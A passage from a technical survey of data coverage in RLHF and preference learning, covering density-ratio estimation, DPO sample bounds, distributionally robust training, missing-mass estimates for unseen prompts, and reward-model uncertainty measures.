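This factor is about 121 for β = 1 and 79 billion for β = 0.1. These are upper limits, so greedy training may need far fewer comparisons in practice. The paper's simulations do not show whether it does, because they used β = 1, only six responses, and online rather than offline learning. Pessimism therefore seems most useful when the penalty is weak or the data come from a model quite different from the reference model.

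### Fresh samples from the current model

The results so far treat coverage as fixed, but in online training it changes as the policy does. Suppose the reference model gives a careful answer about medication 5% of the time. If both responses in a pair come from this model, the chance that exactly one is careful is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. If the first round of training raises the share of careful answers to 30%, that chance rises to 42% in the next batch. The same number of labels then gives over four times as many comparisons between a careful answer and one that isn't.

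Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that DPO can learn much faster when it collects a new batch of labelled pairs from the current policy in each round. If C is the initial coverage coefficient and ε is the accepted error, offline DPO needs on the order of C/ε² samples in the worst case. The online version needs about the larger of C ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R limits the distance between the target policy's parameters and the reference model's. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these are about 100,000 and 3,900 samples, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors. Both methods need about C samples before they learn much. After that, poor coverage still multiplies the number of samples offline DPO needs to become more accurate, but it has little effect on the online version.

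The proof assumes that the policy is a simple function of known features and that the labeller's judgments follow the true preferences. If a flawed AI judge provides the labels, the policy converges to the judge's preferences. Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed selection of prompts and responses, chosen to limit the largest uncertainty about any response. However, the developer would have to solve an optimisation problem for every prompt and have raters judge responses that no model would normally produce.

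### The assumption about prompts

All these guarantees assume that the prompts in training and deployment come from the same distribution. New responses to the same prompts cannot correct a shortage of medication questions. If p(x) is the share of prompt x in training and q(x) its share in deployment, the joint density ratio is again a product of two factors:

[q(x) π(y|x)] / [p(x) μ(y|x)] = q(x)/p(x) × π(y|x)/μ(y|x).

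The theorems assume a single prompt distribution, which sets the first factor to 1. For medication questions in the chatbot example, that factor is 10. Suppose the target policy always gives the careful answer to these questions, but only 5% of the responses to them in the data are careful. The second factor is then 20, so the joint ratio is 10 × 20 = 200, while the theorems would give 20. A dataset of 100,000 responses would contain only 50 careful answers about medication, while 100,000 deployed conversations would contain 10,000.

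For a comparison between two responses from the target policy, the ratio is 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000. The prompt factor appears once because both responses answer the same prompt.

Online training can reduce the response factor, but the prompt factor stays at 10 unless the developer changes the prompts. The reinforcement learning stage does not need human labels, so the developer could use more medication questions there. But the reward model that scores the answers would still have been trained on labelled data with few of these questions.

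*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (February 2026) gives a bound that includes both factors. The reward model's average error in deployment is at most its root-mean-square error in training times a coverage coefficient, which is at most C_prompt × C_pol. C_prompt and C_pol are root-mean-square density ratios over the training data for prompts and responses, respectively, with C_pol taken at the worst prompt. In the example, C_prompt is √1.9 ≈ 1.4 and C_pol is √20 ≈ 4.5, so the product is about 6.2. A training error of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, could therefore become a deployment error of up to 0.31. If the policy matches the data on everyday questions and coding, the exact coefficient is about 4.6. The product is larger because it applies the response mismatch for medication to every kind of prompt.

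"Reward shift" in the paper's title means the gap between the learned reward and a true reward that stays fixed, so the bound does not cover changes in what people want, such as a regulator's new dose limit. It also does not cover kinds of prompt or response that have zero probability in the training distribution. To use the bound, the developer needs to know q(x) and estimate the reward model's error against the true reward, which preference labels do not reveal directly.

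### Training for an unknown shift

A developer who doesn't know the deployment mix can choose a set of plausible mixes and train for the worst of them. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses the set of all distributions within a chosen total-variation distance of the training data. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between shares. For the chatbot it is half of 20 + 11 + 9 percentage points, or 0.2, so the set includes the deployment mix only if the chosen distance is at least 0.2.

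At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples and finds the weights within this radius that make the loss as large as possible. In a batch of 100 with a radius of 0.2, it removes all weight from the 20 examples with the lowest loss and gives it to the one with the highest, which then counts 21 times as much as an ordinary example. This helps with medication questions if they have the highest loss. But the example with the highest loss may also be a pair that a rater mislabelled. The theoretical set includes mixes with new kinds of prompt, but the algorithm can only reweight examples it has.

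The right radius is hard to choose. A two-billion-parameter reward model averaged 72.3% accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, after standard training and 72.9% with a radius of 0.2, a difference about the size of the standard errors. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. Average accuracy dropped to 61.0% with a radius of 0.4 and to 46.4% with a radius of 1.0. When Mandal and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO, the best radius was 0.4 on one test set and 0.8 on another. The guarantee for the policy also assumes that training policies overlap sufficiently with the best one, so the method still needs response coverage.

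A single radius also treats all changes alike. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, October 2026) sets separate limits on how far the proportions of different groups of examples can move, how far each prompt can move in the space of embeddings (the lists of numbers with which a model represents text), and what fraction of preference labels can flip. The third limit allows for some change in what people prefer. If up to 5% of labels can flip, the preference part of the loss is lowest when the preferred response scores log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 higher than the rejected one, whereas standard DPO keeps pushing the two scores apart.

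Moving prompts in embedding space allows for wordings that are not in the data, which reweighting cannot do. But the method attaches the original two responses and their label to the moved prompt. This is reasonable if the new prompt is a paraphrase, but if the prompt moves from a question about headaches to one about insulin, the old responses may not answer it. The experiment on prompt shift replaced words with synonyms, which fits the assumption that the old responses and label still apply. With a model of half a billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 83.2% with standard DPO to 85.5%, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 77.0% to 82.6%. Jian and Yang keep the distribution of response pairs fixed, so the method does not account for a policy that starts to write new kinds of answers. Their convergence guarantee depends on the size of the smallest group, and halving the error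 bound would require roughly 16 times as many examples from that group.

Another October paper, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* by Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), searches for response pairs that the data don't cover, while keeping the distribution of prompts fixed. It sets up a Stackelberg game between two language models, in which the first answers a prompt and the second sees that answer and writes an alternative. The second model tries to make an ensemble of preference models disagree about which response is better, and the first tries to write answers that make this difficult. Human raters could then label the pairs with the most disagreement. In small experiments with a synthetic judge instead of human raters, the trained models found more pairs on which the ensemble's average preference was wrong than the reference models did.

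The method makes no assumption about how user requests will change, but KL penalties restrict its search for responses by keeping both players close to their reference models. In the theoretical solution, the second player can make a response at most exp(1/(4τ)) times as common as its reference model does, where τ is the strength of its penalty. For τ = 0.05, this is a factor of about 148, so a response with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never come up. The search also relies on disagreement among the models in an ensemble as a sign of error, but Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that all the models may agree on the wrong response. For example, if raters always chose the longer of two short answers, every model might confidently prefer an answer that is far too long.

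## Estimating coverage from samples

To use any of these bounds, a developer needs a value for the coverage coefficient. The coefficient is a ratio of probabilities, but the developer has only samples: the training examples, some model responses and perhaps a log of conversations. Steier lists confidence intervals for coverage estimates as an open problem, partly because the best achievable accuracy for density ratios in high dimensions is not fully known. Estimation faces several separate obstacles, and the best workaround for each tends to measure something slightly different from the coefficient.

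### The best policy is unknown

Nobody knows the best policy before training, so the natural substitute is the model the developer is about to deploy. The coefficient then shows only whether the data support what this particular model does, and no longer whether they were good enough to learn from. That is arguably more useful to know before a release, though the developer has to repeat the estimate for each new version of the model.

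In single-turn chat the substitution is easy, since the developer can sample the model's responses to any prompt and read off their probabilities. In multi-step work, the developer also has to estimate which states the model reaches. *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because estimating which states a policy reaches requires data that already cover those states. The paper's solution is to collect new data one step at a time. For a fixed log, Steier suggests running the policy in a learned model of the environment, but such a model is least reliable where the log has little data. For the agent that looks up patient records, the learned model would have to predict what the database returns for queries that never appear in the log.

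### The probability of the data is unknown

The denominator of the density ratio is the probability that the source of the data would produce a given response. If a known model wrote the data, the developer can compute this probability directly. For example, if the deployed model gives a response a log-probability of −40 and the model that wrote the data gives it −43, the density ratio is e³, or about 20. The developer needs the exact version of the model that wrote the data and its sampling settings, since a different temperature changes the probabilities.

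This also works for some policies that have no explicit formula. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a model and returns the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows that samples from the reference model are enough to estimate how much more often best-of-N gives a response than the reference model does. If F is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher, and ties are negligible, the ratio is about

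N × Fᴺ⁻¹.

For N = 16, the ratio is 16 for the very best responses, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and about 0.0005 at the median. Estimating F from a limited number of samples biases the ratio somewhat. If the two responses in a logged pair were not independent, the developer needs their joint distribution, which cannot be estimated from separate samples of each response.

No record exists of the probability that a person would write a certain answer, as a contractor, or ask a certain question, as a user. The developer has to estimate the ratio from two samples of text.

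### Density ratios from a classifier

The standard method is to train a classifier to tell the two piles apart. Put equal numbers of training prompts and deployment prompts together, and let c(x) be the probability that prompt x came from deployment. If p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities in training and deployment, Bayes' rule gives

c(x) = q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], so q(x)/p(x) = c(x) / [1 − c(x)].

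When the training and deployment samples are the same size, the density ratio equals the classifier's odds that a prompt came from deployment. For example, if medication questions make up 1% of training prompts and 10% of deployment traffic, a perfect classifier gives them a 10/11 ≈ 0.91 probability of coming from deployment, so the odds are 10. If the samples differ in size, the developer multiplies the odds by the number of training prompts divided by the number of deployment prompts. With 100,000 training prompts and 10,000 deployment prompts, each sample contains 1,000 medication questions, so the probability is 0.5 and the odds are 1. Multiplying by 100,000/10,000 gives the correct ratio of 10.

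This method is appealing because nobody has to sort prompts into categories. But the classifier will use any difference it can find. If every deployed prompt starts with a line containing the date and no training prompt does, the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, even if users ask the same questions that appear in the training data. The ratio for the full text is infinite in this case, but it doesn't measure how well the training data covers the questions.

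The method also fails when the two sets barely overlap. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, explain why with two bell curves of width 1, centred at m and −m. The true ratio at a point x is exp(2mx), so logistic regression should learn a weight of 2m. With m = 4 and 1,000 samples from each curve, there is about a 94% chance that every sample from the right-hand curve is positive and every sample from the left-hand one negative. The classifier can then always improve its fit by increasing the weight, so the estimated ratio at x = 1 grows without limit, while the true ratio is e⁸ ≈ 3,000. To prevent this, the developer needs samples from the region between the curves, and the number required grows exponentially with m².

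Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, it appeared once the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A classifier could be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the ratio poorly, because it could tell the two sets of samples apart without getting the probabilities exactly right. More data helped very little. In a test with one parameter to fit, multiplying the sample size by a given factor reduced the error by only a fixed amount each time.

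Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets that gradually turn one dataset into the other, estimate the ratio for each link, and multiply the results. A ratio of a billion, for example, could become the product of three ratios of a thousand. However, *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that this introduces a distribution shift of its own, because each link's classifier is trained on its own intermediate data but the final estimate applies all of them to the original data. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch but did not find that it caused problems in their experiments.

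Choi and colleagues map the training and deployment samples into a common space where they lie closer together. The mapping is reversible, so it leaves the true density ratios between the two sets unchanged. Comparing the samples using a reward model's internal features is much simpler, but it does not guarantee that these ratios stay the same.

A third option is to estimate a quantity that cannot become infinite. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, use such a quantity to train language models on preferred and rejected responses. For coverage, it would be

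q(x) / [αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)],

which compares deployment with a mixture of deployment and training and is never larger than 1/α. With α = 0.1, medication questions have a relative ratio of 5.3. A kind of prompt 1,000 times as common in deployment as in training has 9.9, and a kind absent from training has 10. So the estimate is stable, but it hardly distinguishes poor coverage from none.

### How large a gap can anyone prove?

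McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method, however good its classifier, can use N samples to guarantee with high confidence that a KL divergence is larger than about ln N. This limit is 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples and 13.8 nats for a million.

To prove the theorem, suppose the training prompts come from a mixture in which a fraction 1/N is deployment traffic. Every prompt then has at least 1/N of its deployment probability in training, so the density ratio of deployment to training never exceeds N, and the KL divergence is at most ln N. But a sample of N training prompts has at least a one-in-four chance of containing nothing from the deployment part of the mixture. A developer who sees such a sample cannot rule out the mixture, so any guarantee has to allow for it. The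 theorem holds even if the developer knows the deployment distribution exactly. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a version for two distributions known only through samples, as training and deployment distributions normally are.

Proving that a gap is small is even harder. If a kind of request makes up one in a billion deployed prompts and never occurs in training, the KL divergence is infinite, and no realistic sample would reveal it. Any finite upper limit on the divergence therefore depends on an assumption about what the developer hasn't seen.

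### The maximum is out of reach

The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio across all kinds of request, and the largest ratio often belongs to a rare kind. A kind of request that makes up 0.1% of traffic has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500 prompts. The largest ratio in a sample therefore tends to rise as the sample grows, and it is never clear when to stop sampling.

Steier recommends clipping the estimated ratios at some maximum and then reporting more stable summaries of them. One is the effective sample size,

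(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the estimated ratio for training example i. It is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative as the weighted dataset. Another is the 99th percentile of the ratios. As rules of thumb, Steier asks for an effective sample size of at least 200 and a 99th percentile of at most 30. In a worked example, an agent crosses a grid of 100 squares, and the log contains 5,000 episodes of random movement. At the worst step the effective sample size is only 74, and the 99th percentile is 115. Another 200 episodes, directed at the poorly covered squares, change these figures to 312 and 21.

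The chatbot example shows that both summaries can miss a kind of question that is rare or absent in the training data. With 100,000 training prompts, the effective sample size is about 52,000, which passes easily. The 99th percentile is 1.38, the ratio for coding, because medication questions, which have the highest ratios, make up only 1% of the training data. If the training set had 30% coding and no medication questions, the effective sample size would rise to 91,000, because the formula uses only the ratios of training examples and so leaves out any kind of question that is absent from them.

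A developer can avoid this by calculating the quantile over deployment prompts instead. Medication questions make up 10% of deployment traffic, so the 95th percentile becomes 10, or infinite if the training data contains none. This requires a log of real traffic and a ratio estimate that is reliable for unfamiliar prompts, where classifiers perform worst.

### Long responses

Ratios multiply over the tokens of a response, as they do over the steps of an agent's task. If the deployed model gives each token 1.1 times the probability that the data source does, the ratio for a 500-token response is 1.1⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10²⁰. Some tokens will have ratios below 1, which offsets part of the growth, but the average log-ratio over the deployed model's own responses is the KL divergence, which is never negative and generally grows with length. At 1.1 per token, the log-ratio passes 20 after about 210 tokens.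 Rhodes and colleagues found that classifiers fail at that level.

Recorded log-probabilities are enough to calculate such a ratio, but not to interpret it. A coefficient of 10²⁰ would make any of the earlier bounds useless, even though a reader may consider the two models' answers equivalent.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that is less sensitive to extreme ratios. Let π be the distribution that produced the responses in the data, and π̂ a model trained on them. The coverage profile is

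Cov(N) = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N],

where x is a random prompt and y a response from π. In words, it is the share of responses that the model gives at least N times too rarely. For example, if 90% of responses have a ratio near 1, 8% have a ratio of 100 and 2% have a ratio of a billion, then Cov(10) is 10% and Cov(1,000) is 2%. The maximum would be a billion.

A model that gives a good response N times too rarely can often still find it in several times N attempts. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling falls short of a target policy by at most Cov(M) + ε if it draws at least 2M ln(1/ε) responses and Cov(M) is no more than a half. For M = 50 and ε = 1%, that is about 460 responses. They also prove that for any model and target policy, some task exists on which best-of-N loses at least half of Cov(2N). The profile in these results compares the model with the target policy rather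 than with the data, so applying them to a profile measured against the data requires that the data contain good responses. If a tenth of the responses in the data are correct and the profile at N/10 is 1%, the upper bound on the loss is about 10%.

The KL divergence limits the profile:

Cov(N) ≤ KL / (ln N − 1) for N > e.

With a KL divergence of 2 nats, Cov(1,000) is at most 34%, and N must reach about 1.3 billion before the bound falls to 10%. The bound is close to the best possible for some pairs of distributions, but it can be far above the true value. For example, if a response is so rare that the training data happen not to include it, and the model therefore gives it zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite, but the profile at any N is only as large as the response's true share.

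Chen and colleagues tested the profile on small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. In one experiment, each graph had four valid paths, and a hidden rule determined which one was right. The rule was reversed for 10% of the graphs, and the models couldn't infer which version applied. KL divergence fell steadily during training, but the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse as the models fitted the common rule at the expense of the rare one. For large N, the profile predicted how often a model found the right path within N attempts better than KL divergence did. A developer who chose the final checkpoint for its low KL divergence would have chosen a worse starting point for further training.

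Another experiment varied the path length. In 5% of the graphs, half of the steps required a choice between two nodes under a rule too hard for the model to learn. If the model guesses, each choice doubles the density ratio, which reaches 16 for paths with 8 intermediate steps and 4,096 for paths with 24. The KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, but the profile after training did not, because these graphs cannot add more than 5% to it.

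Both quantities could be calculated in this case because the data came from rules written for the study. The paper notes that neither can be estimated in general, since both depend on the unknown probability π(y|x). The exception is when the data come from a known teacher model whose log-probabilities are available.

For other data, they suggest a tournament between candidate models. For each candidate and rival, the developer counts the responses in the data to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the candidate does. The winner is the candidate whose highest count against any rival is smallest. The tournament requires only the candidates' probabilities and is a good way to choose between checkpoints, but it doesn't measure the absolute level of coverage. If all the candidates give a good response similarly tiny probabilities, that response won't count against any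 of them.

The profile describes how well a model covers the responses in a dataset, whereas the coefficients of offline reinforcement learning describe how well a dataset covers a policy. Like the theorems on preference learning, the analysis by Chen and colleagues assumes a single distribution of prompts. If the chatbot's model covered none of the good responses to medication questions but all the others, its profile would be 1% on training prompts and 10% in deployment. A model can therefore have a low profile on the training mix and still fail completely on the questions that hospital staff ask most.

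### Kinds of prompt that nobody has seen

For prompts, a developer can at least estimate how much is missing. The method is named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing and, as Skorski (2021) recounts in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, goes back to their codebreaking in the Second World War. Sort a sample of n prompts into kinds and count the kinds that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the share of future traffic that belongs to kinds not yet seen, is

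(number of kinds seen once) / n.

If 120 kinds appear once among 10,000 prompts, about 1.2% of future prompts should be of a new kind.

This works because the next prompt should be new about as often as a prompt in the sample would have been new to someone who had seen the other 9,999. A sampled prompt would have been new if its kind appears only once in the sample, which is true of 120 of the 10,000 prompts, or 1.2%.

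The calculation assumes that the n prompts are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Under this assumption, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an upper bound of exp(−ε²n) on the probability that the true missing mass exceeds its average by ε or more. For 10,000 prompts, the missing mass is no more than 1.7 percentage points above average at least 95% of the time. This margin is small relative to an estimate of 20%, but larger than an estimate of 1.2%.

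Relative accuracy is harder to guarantee. If every kind in the sample appears at least twice, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, though the missing mass may not be. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator has a relative error that shrinks to zero for every distribution as the sample grows. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), Good–Turing's relative error does shrink to zero if the shares of rare kinds fall off roughly as a power law. User requests may well follow such a pattern, but a developer would have to assume that they do.

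The estimate depends even more on how a kind is defined. With the three broad kinds used for the chatbot, the same 10,000 prompts contain no kind that appears only once, and the estimate is zero. If a kind is an exact string of text, nearly every long prompt is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. The 1.2% figure is meaningful only with the classification that produced it. Text-similarity scores have the same problem, because someone has to choose how similar two prompts must be to count as one kind.

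Repeated requests from the same person also distort the estimate. If one user sends 50 variants of a question that nobody else asks, that kind of request counts as seen 50 times, although it would be missing from the sample without that user. A developer who wants to know about new users should count the kinds that only one *user* asked about, then divide by the sum of the number of kinds each user asked about.

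Developers can also easily apply the method to the wrong sample. If the 10,000 prompts come from the training set, the 1.2% refers to further prompts from the same contractors or the same interface. It applies to deployment only if users there ask for the same things in the same proportions, which is the assumption in doubt. A developer with a log of real traffic can count how many logged prompts belong to kinds absent from training. If 300 of 10,000 do, about 3% of traffic is uncovered. The developer can then use Good–Turing to estimate how much future traffic will resemble nothing in the log.

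Predictions for much larger samples are unreliable. The Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many new kinds will appear if the sample grows by a factor of 1 + t. With Φ₁ for the number of kinds seen once, Φ₂ for those seen twice and so on, the estimate is

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that this estimator performs well up to t = 1, a doubling of the sample, but can become unstable beyond that. Suppose 120 kinds appear once, 60 twice, 40 three times and 30 four times, with the pattern continuing. For t = 1, the sum is 120 − 60 + 40 − 30 and so on, which settles at about 83 new kinds. For t = 3, the terms are 360 − 540 + 1,080 − 2,430 and so on, and the sum swings more and more widely. A pilot with 10,000 prompts therefore provides some information about the next 10,000 but very little about the first million.

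### When a particular kind never appears

Sometimes the developer has a specific kind of request in mind, such as questions about insulin pumps, and finds none in the sample. If its true share is p, the chance of seeing none among n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if something never happens in n trials, its probability is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If a sample of 10,000 prompts contains no questions about insulin pumps, such questions could still make up 0.03% of prompts, or 300 a day for a service that handles a million prompts daily. Likewise, if a test of 3,000 conversations produces no harmful answers, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%.

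The limit of 0.03% is consistent with a missing mass of 1.2%. The rule of three limits the probability of one kind that the developer named in advance, while the missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that nobody thought to name. Each of these may be extremely rare, but there may be thousands of them. If the developer lists 100 kinds beforehand and the sample contains none of them, the 0.03% limit applies to the whole list combined, because "any kind on the list" is also a single event that never happened in the sample.

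The rule assumes that every occurrence of the event is recognised. If the software that labels prompts detects only half of the questions about insulin pumps, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Audits of training data can also miss rare examples. If a reviewer reads 10,000 random examples from a demonstration set of nine million and finds none about insulin pumps, the full set could still contain up to about 2,700.

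Neither estimate allows for a change in who uses the model. If a hospital adopts the chatbot next month, we can't use 10,000 prompts from the general public to put an upper limit on how often the hospital's staff will ask about insulin pumps.

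## Measuring coverage in a reward model's internal features

A reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer calculates the score from them. A judgment that changes the weight of one feature changes the score of every response that has it, including answers to prompts that no rater saw. The data may therefore cover a question about insulin pumps, even if no training prompt concerns them, through the features that its answers share with answers about other devices, such as blood-pressure monitors. Counting kinds of prompt misses this because it treats each kind as unrelated to the others. It would give insulin pumps a count of zero even if the data contained thousands of judgments about blood-pressure monitors.

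### Directions instead of prompts

Zhu and colleagues assume a linear reward,

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is a list of d features and θ contains a weight for each. In a language model, φ is usually the output of the network without its last layer. The analysis treats φ as fixed, so training only has to find the weights.

A rater's choice depends on the difference between the features of the two responses, z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). Features that depend only on the prompt cancel out. A question on a new subject is therefore uncovered only if its answers differ in ways that the answers in the data did not. For n comparisons, the covariance matrix of these differences is

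M = (z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ) / n.

Its diagonal entries show how much the recorded pairs differed in each feature, and the other entries show which differences occurred together.

If M is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fitted reward's root-mean-square error on the recorded comparisons is at most

A = K √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) / γ.

Here K is a constant and γ = 1/(2 + eᴰ + e⁻ᴰ), where D is the largest possible difference in reward between two responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error on any new comparison z is then at most

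A × √(zᵀM⁻¹z).

The square root is an uncertainty multiplier. It is the linear version of Zhan and colleagues' coefficient, which is the largest possible error on the new comparison relative to the typical error on the recorded ones. Unlike a density ratio, it can be computed without knowing the probability of any prompt or response.

Suppose there are two features and 100 comparisons. In 99 of them the responses differ by one unit in the first feature only, and in the remaining one they differ by one unit in the second only. Then M = diag(0.99, 0.01). The multiplier is 1/√0.99 ≈ 1 for the first feature and 1/√0.01 = 10 for the second. For a pair that differs by one unit in both, it is √(1/0.99 + 1/0.01) ≈ 10.05, so the poorly covered feature accounts for nearly all of it.

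In this case the matrix does little more than count comparisons, but it is more useful when the features vary together. Suppose 50 pairs differ by (1, 1), or one more unit of each feature, and 50 differ by (1, −1). M is then the identity matrix, and the multiplier for (1, 0) is 1. No recorded pair differs in the first feature alone, but the data still cover that difference because the two recorded differences add up to (2, 0). If all 100 pairs differ by (1, 1), the multiplier for (1, 0) is infinite. For example, if the more careful answer is always longer, we cannot tell from the labels which of the two properties raters liked.

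The bound is usually too loose to serve as a guarantee. With D = 3, 1/γ is about 22, because when one response is much better, raters nearly always choose it, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, A is about 22 × 0.2 = 4.5 before multiplying by K, already more than the largest possible difference in reward. In practice, developers use the multiplier to rank responses by uncertainty and tune the size of the penalty by experiment.

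### Why the most likely reward can mislead

Maximum likelihood doesn't account for how many comparisons support each weight. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can fail badly, using a construction that matches the example with 99 comparisons for one weight and one for the other. Suppose the first feature is that an answer cites a source, worth 0.1, the second is that it omits a necessary warning, worth −1, and there are four possible answers.

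| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the warning, no source | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Gives the warning and a source | (1, 0) | 0.1 |
| Omits the warning, no source | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Omits the warning, cites a source | (1, 1) | −0.9 |

In 99 comparisons, both answers omit the warning and one cites a source. In the remaining comparison, neither answer cites a source and one omits the warning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater prefers the answer without the warning 27% of the time. When that happens, maximum likelihood gives omission a positive weight, and the learner picks an answer without the warning, whose reward is at least 1 lower than the best answer's. The average loss is therefore at least 0.27, and adding comparisons of the first type does not reduce it.

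The pessimistic version subtracts A times the multiplier from each answer's estimated advantage over a reference answer. Suppose the reference is the first answer in the table, which scores 0. If the error bound holds, both answers that omit the warning score below 0, because their true rewards are below 0. The learner therefore chooses one of the other two answers and loses at most 0.1. With enough data, the learner chooses the best answer, whose multiplier is about 1 even though no comparison includes it.

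The choice of reference matters a lot. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. In this example, that vector belongs to the answer with no warning and no source, which appears in all 100 comparisons. Relative to it, both answers with a warning have a multiplier of at least 10, so a pessimistic learner would probably keep omitting the warning even if the one rater had preferred the answer that included it.

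The guarantee also concerns the policy's average features over all prompts. If the policy adds a warning on half the prompts and drops one on the other half, the changes average to zero, so the policy can look well covered even if its answers to individual prompts are not.

The same matrix can guide data collection. Zhu and colleagues point out that a developer could ask raters to label the pair with the largest multiplier next. In the example, one more comparison about the warning would reduce the multiplier for that feature from 10 to about 7.1, while another about sources would change almost nothing.

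All of this assumes that the features are fixed. When the reward is nonlinear in its parameters, as in any reward model whose features are also trained, the paper's error bound has a term that does not shrink as the amount of data grows.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) calculated a similar multiplier from the reward model's last-layer features in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, an early application to language models. To test it, they used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human preferences and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on its labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller model and recorded the policy's responses every ten steps.

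As training went on, the gap between the two reward models' scores grew, and the uncertainty estimate generally rose with it. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries of Reddit posts, and using five models did not fix this. The responses changed during the experiment, but the prompts came from the same two datasets throughout.

The policy trained with this uncertainty estimate won 75% of comparisons with standard reinforcement learning on summarisation and lost 18%. Part of the gain came from the method's use of reference responses. Against a baseline with the same references but no uncertainty term, it won 55% and lost 39%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the corresponding figures were 35.5% and 25%.

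Unlike the linear theory, the method uses a matrix that adds up the features of individual responses, not the differences within pairs. In the example with the warning, 199 of the 200 recorded answers omit it, so omission counts as very familiar. Ignoring regularisation, the uncertainty is 0.10 for the answer with neither warning nor source and 0.14 for the best answer. Using differences on the same scale (the multiplier divided by √n) gives 1 and 0.10 respectively, so adding up individual responses ranks the two answers' uncertainty in the wrong order.

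### Compressed features and outliers

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) changed the features the reward model learns. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and response into 128 or 256 numbers through an information bottleneck. Training favours features that predict the rater's choice and penalises them for carrying any other information about the text.

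They then measured how far a response lies from those the model gave before reinforcement learning, using the Mahalanobis distance

√((s − m)ᵀS⁻¹(s − m)),

where s is the response's compressed features, and m and S are the mean and covariance of the earlier responses' features. This has the same form as the uncertainty multiplier. If the earlier features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, only 1% of responses from the original model should exceed a certain distance. With 128 features, this threshold is about 13.0, compared with a typical distance of 11.3.

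Miao and colleagues tested the measure on four models of seven or eight billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses that seemed to exploit the reward model, and these had much larger distances than other responses. Because the test compared responses before and after reinforcement learning, it measured response shift. The team also tested the reward model itself on prompts from other sources, where it was 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points more accurate than a standard reward model. This higher accuracy does not show that the distance can detect unfamiliar prompts.

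GPT-4 checked for only three faults: repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. A fluent answer that gives the wrong dose has none of these faults, so the experiment cannot show whether such an answer would be an outlier.

Penalizing the distance during training worked better than the usual KL penalty in some settings. With Llama 3 8B and the same InfoRM reward model, GPT-4 rated the distance-penalty policy better on 62.4% of helpfulness prompts and the KL-penalty policy better on 16.8%. On harmlessness prompts the margin was smaller, 32.0% to 26.0%.

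Miao and colleagues show that, for a linear reward, this penalty is a form of pessimism. Their proof assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent and that features average zero, which makes the covariance of feature differences about twice the covariance of individual responses' features. But both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the features that depend on it. These features vary a lot across responses to different prompts but cancel within pairs, so the distance can make them look well covered even though the comparisons contain no information about their weights.

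### Intervals with a stated error rate

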